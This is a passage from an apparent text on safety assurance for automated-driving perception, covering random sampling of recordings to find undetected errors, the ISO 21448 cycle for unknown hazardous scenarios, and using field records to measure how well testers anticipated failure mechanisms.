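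Alarms cannot show how many errors pass every check. If the cars save a recording only when an alarm goes off, every error in the collection will be a detected one, and the share detected will appear to be 100 per cent. The cars should therefore also save some recordings at random. People or better sensors can then establish the true distances, and the team can count the dangerous errors that raised no alarm. This can take a long time, because such errors may be rare.

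*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the ISO 21448 cycle, in which engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and add each one they find to the known scenarios that the system must handle. An incident can reveal such a scenario. The team then has to add a test and revise any claim in the safety case that the incident contradicts.

Werling and colleagues point out that the cars already on the road usually have an earlier generation of sensors. Field data from these cars can show how often a vehicle blocks part of a lane, but not how well the new sensors will detect it.

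The team can also use field records to measure how well the testers guess. Suppose engineers find 20 failure mechanisms in the first months of test driving, and 13 of them were on a list that the testers had completed beforehand. The testers had foreseen 65 per cent, and the other seven show where to look for more. If five of the seven involve dirty windscreens, the team should consult the workshops. The team has to make this comparison with a network that developers have not yet repaired. Otherwise the count will omit the best guesses, because the repairs they led to will have prevented those failures on the road.
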